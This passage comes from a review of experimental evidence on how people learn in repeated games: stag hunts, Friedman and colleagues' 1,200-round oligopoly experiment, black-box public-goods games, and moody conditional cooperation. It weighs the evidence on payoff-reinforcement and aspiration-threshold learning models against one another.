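In Battalio and colleagues' games, people gave up on stag fastest where they lost the most by making a mistake. Payoff reinforcement predicts this because its drift is proportional to the difference between the average payoffs of stag and hare. Belief learners would do the same if they made fewer mistakes when mistakes lost them more. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* offers another explanation. It compares three stag hunts and measures the range of stag's payoffs relative to the range of hare's. Changing that ratio shifted choices sharply, but increasing the loss from a mistake while holding the ratio constant had no effect. The people in Battalio and colleagues'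 games may therefore have been responding to the spread of payoffs rather than the size of their losses.

In the costliest of the three games, a hare hunter earns less when the partner hunts stag, as in the running example. Under Bendor and colleagues' test, a fixed pair should therefore abandon hare, but people chose hare more often in this game than in the other two. That doesn't refute the test, because a hare hunter disappointed by one partner then plays with someone else.

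Dal Bó and colleagues left out treatments in which partners stayed together throughout, but some of their pairs met more often than others. Among games with a tipping point of 80%, only 13% of people chose stag in round 8 where the same two people met at most twice. The share was 31% to 71% where eight people paired off at random for 75 rounds, so any two could expect to meet about eleven times. The payoffs differed too, so this is weak evidence that repetition helps. It also doesn't suggest that people use satisfaction thresholds, because by round 8 any two people had met only about once, which leaves little time for one player's search to affect another's payoffs. They may have chosen stag because they expected to meet again, which a learner who sees only past payoffs can't do.

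Attitudes to risk could also move the tipping point, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' model. Some of the experiments paid people in lottery tickets instead of money, which is meant to make them act as if they were neutral to risk. Dal Bó and colleagues found that this made no consistent difference. They confirmed the result in a new experiment, in which people played sixteen stag hunts at once. In games with middling tipping points, people chose stag less often than in the older experiments, so the setting mattered as well as the payoffs.

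Groups that have settled on hare tend to stay there, which resembles the lock-in in the learning models. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* tests the effect of history by assigning groups' histories at random. A bad history does make the efficient equilibrium harder to reach, but comparisons between groups whose histories came from their own play exaggerate the effect, partly because people's attitudes to risk influenced those histories. That influence is slightly at odds with the lottery results.

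In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), people played seven stag hunts with new partners and no feedback. Hunting hare paid a guaranteed amount, as in the safe-B variant. The experimenters scored each person by how strongly their choices responded to the attraction of trying for stag. Without feedback, players could not learn by reinforcement, so any such response must have come from reasoning about the payoffs.

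### Firms that meet for 1,200 rounds

Fixed partners are common in experiments on oligopoly, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Together, firms earn the most by restricting output, but each could then gain by producing more. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had 72 students play such a game for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in groups of two or three that changed every 400 rounds. The students did not know how profits depended on output, but after each round they saw everyone's output and profit.

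| Profit per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 69 | 49 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 23.3 |
| Price equal to cost | 10 | 10 |
| Median, rounds 1–50 | 23.7 | 16.5 |
| Median, rounds 401–800 | 63.1 | 21.2 |
| Median, rounds 801–1,200 | 68.5 | 26.7 |

Earlier experiments stopped after about 50 rounds, when competition was still fierce. In later rounds, output fell below the Nash level without pausing there. This pattern counts against Roth and Erev's rule, which, as Friedman and colleagues note, leads to the Nash equilibrium in this game. It agrees with Bendor and colleagues' result that firms that judge profits by their usual level can settle only on full collusion.

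How people reached this outcome gives less support to threshold models. In the first 50 rounds, players in pairs closed on average about 59% of the gap to the higher output, and the firm with the higher output earns more whenever the price exceeds the cost. By the last 50 rounds, players had largely stopped doing this and instead closed about 32% of the gap to their partner's output, whether it was higher or lower. Matching makes cheating unprofitable because the partner soon follows, and it rewards a player who cuts output. A learner that sees only its own payoffs cannot match, because it cannot see its partner's choice.

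Players also used a rule closer to satisficing. They kept moving their output in the same direction after their profit rose and reversed direction after it fell. The satisfaction threshold in this rule is the previous round's profit. In theory, the rule leads to full collusion when both firms follow it at the same time. Friedman and colleagues suspect that people stopped copying the more successful firm because they were dissatisfied with low profits, but they did not measure dissatisfaction.

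People also thought ahead. Collusion broke down in the last few rounds of a block, when a cheated partner had little time to respond. In a quiz after some of the two-firm sessions, all twelve players recognised that a firm could gain by cheating on a nearly collusive partner. But they had not learned the game's best replies, as none recognised that doubling their own output against a partner producing the Nash output would lower their profit.

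Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with a more standard demand curve and groups that stayed together for all 1,200 rounds. Three of the six pairs sustained full collusion and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the six groups of four colluded permanently. One came close around round 800 but drifted back, and three hovered near the level where price equals cost. A search for satisfactory payoffs would produce this difference, since four people rarely happen to hold back in the same way at the same time. Matching is also harder in a group of four, because punishing a cheater hurts everyone. Six pairs and six groups of four are too few to measure how often each outcome occurs.

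### Contributing to a black box

An experimenter has to hide the game from the players to rule out both matching and reasoning about the partner. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues did this in *Learning in a black box* (2016), using a public-goods game, in which people divide money between themselves and a shared pot. Their 236 subjects made 80 decisions each. In every round, each player had 40 coins, and the computer put players into new groups of four, multiplied the coins in each group's pot and split them equally among its members. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed coin returned 0.4 coins to its owner, so a player earned most by keeping everything. With a multiplier of 6.4, it returned 1.6 coins, so a player earned most by contributing everything.

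In the black-box condition, the instructions told players only that a mathematical function with a random component would determine their payout from the coins they put in, and did not mention other people. Nax and colleagues then compared players' choices after their payoff fell with their choices after it rose or stayed the same.

| | After a fall | After a rise or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
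| Average size of a change, in coins | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Returned to the old contribution after trying another | 21% | 8% |

All three differences are highly significant. They match the general pattern of rules such as Young's trial-and-error learning, where players search more widely when disappointed and abandon experiments that fail. However, the results rule out strict versions of these rules, because two thirds of players changed their contribution even when their payoff had not fallen, whereas players in Karandikar and colleagues' model always repeat a satisfactory action.

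Payoff reinforcement could explain part of the table. A payoff that has just risen is usually large, and larger payoffs strengthen the chosen action more. If they also strengthen similar actions, as in Roth and Erev's version with experimentation, players should make smaller changes after large payoffs. Nax and colleagues tested for these patterns without fitting competing models, so their data don't show whether a threshold is needed.

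The comparison with the previous payoff also leaves open how quickly people's aspiration levels adjust. If people use the last round's payoff as their aspiration level, it adjusts about as fast as possible, which favours hare in the stag hunt.

The same asymmetries appeared among players who knew the rules and saw what others contributed. With the low multiplier, contributions fell towards zero in every condition. Researchers have long disputed why such declines happen. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes the two main explanations. Either cooperative people become disappointed as they discover that others contribute less than they expected, or self-interested people gradually learn that contributing doesn't pay.

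Self-interested learning should be slower when a player's own contribution has less visible effect on their payoff. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West found this in black-box games with groups of 3 or 12 people, according to *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*. In 237 published public-goods games, contributions also declined more slowly where players' contributions were less closely linked to their own payoffs. This supports learning from payoffs, with or without a threshold, and is harder to explain by disappointment with other people. But the published games also differed in many other ways.

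### Moody cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In repeated dilemmas with several players, people tend to cooperate when many others have just cooperated. Researchers call this conditional cooperation, and a concern for fairness could explain it. In a "moody" form, people also cooperate less if they themselves defected in the previous round, which a concern for fairness doesn't obviously explain.

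Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, showed that a learner with an aspiration level can produce both patterns. For example, suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report earns the average payoff from playing everyone else in the group, and follows Bush and Mosteller's rule with a threshold of 2.5, a step size of 0.5 and an even chance of each action. The table gives the player's chance of cooperating in the next round.

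| Player's last move | Everyone else cooperated | Nobody else cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 58% | 25% |
| Defected | 25% | 58% |

A player who cooperates among cooperators earns 3, is satisfied and becomes more likely to cooperate again, while one who cooperates among defectors earns 1 and becomes less likely to. The player looks like a conditional cooperator without knowing what anyone else did. After a defection the pattern reverses, because a player who defects among cooperators earns 4 and becomes more likely to defect again. Since probabilities carry over from round to round, a player who has just defected was also more likely to be in a defecting phase already.

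In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017), Horita, Takezawa and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups and a public-goods game, and found moody conditional cooperation in both. Reinforcement models described the choices about as well as a model that simply assumes the moody pattern. But a player's own last move mostly changed how much they cooperated overall, not how they responded to others. These players therefore did not show the reversal in the table's second row, which is the most distinctive prediction of a threshold.

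Fixed differences between people could make a group look moody, with players more likely to cooperate if they have just cooperated, even without any learning. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid, reports that 25% to 45% of players almost always defected or almost always cooperated. Suppose 30% of a group always defect and the rest cooperate half the time, whatever happens. Players who have just cooperated will cooperate again 50% of the time. Players who have just defected will cooperate only about 27% of the time, because they include all the habitual defectors.

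Players in the grid experiment showed no sign of imitating their most successful neighbour, so imitation is a less likely explanation there than among the oligopolists. Fixed neighbours didn't raise cooperation. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) found that Bush and Mosteller's rule approximately reproduces how the benefit of cooperation and the number of neighbours affect whether fixed networks help people cooperate. This tests the rule more broadly than the moody pattern alone, but it still compares the rule with group averages, which learners and habitual types can both produce.
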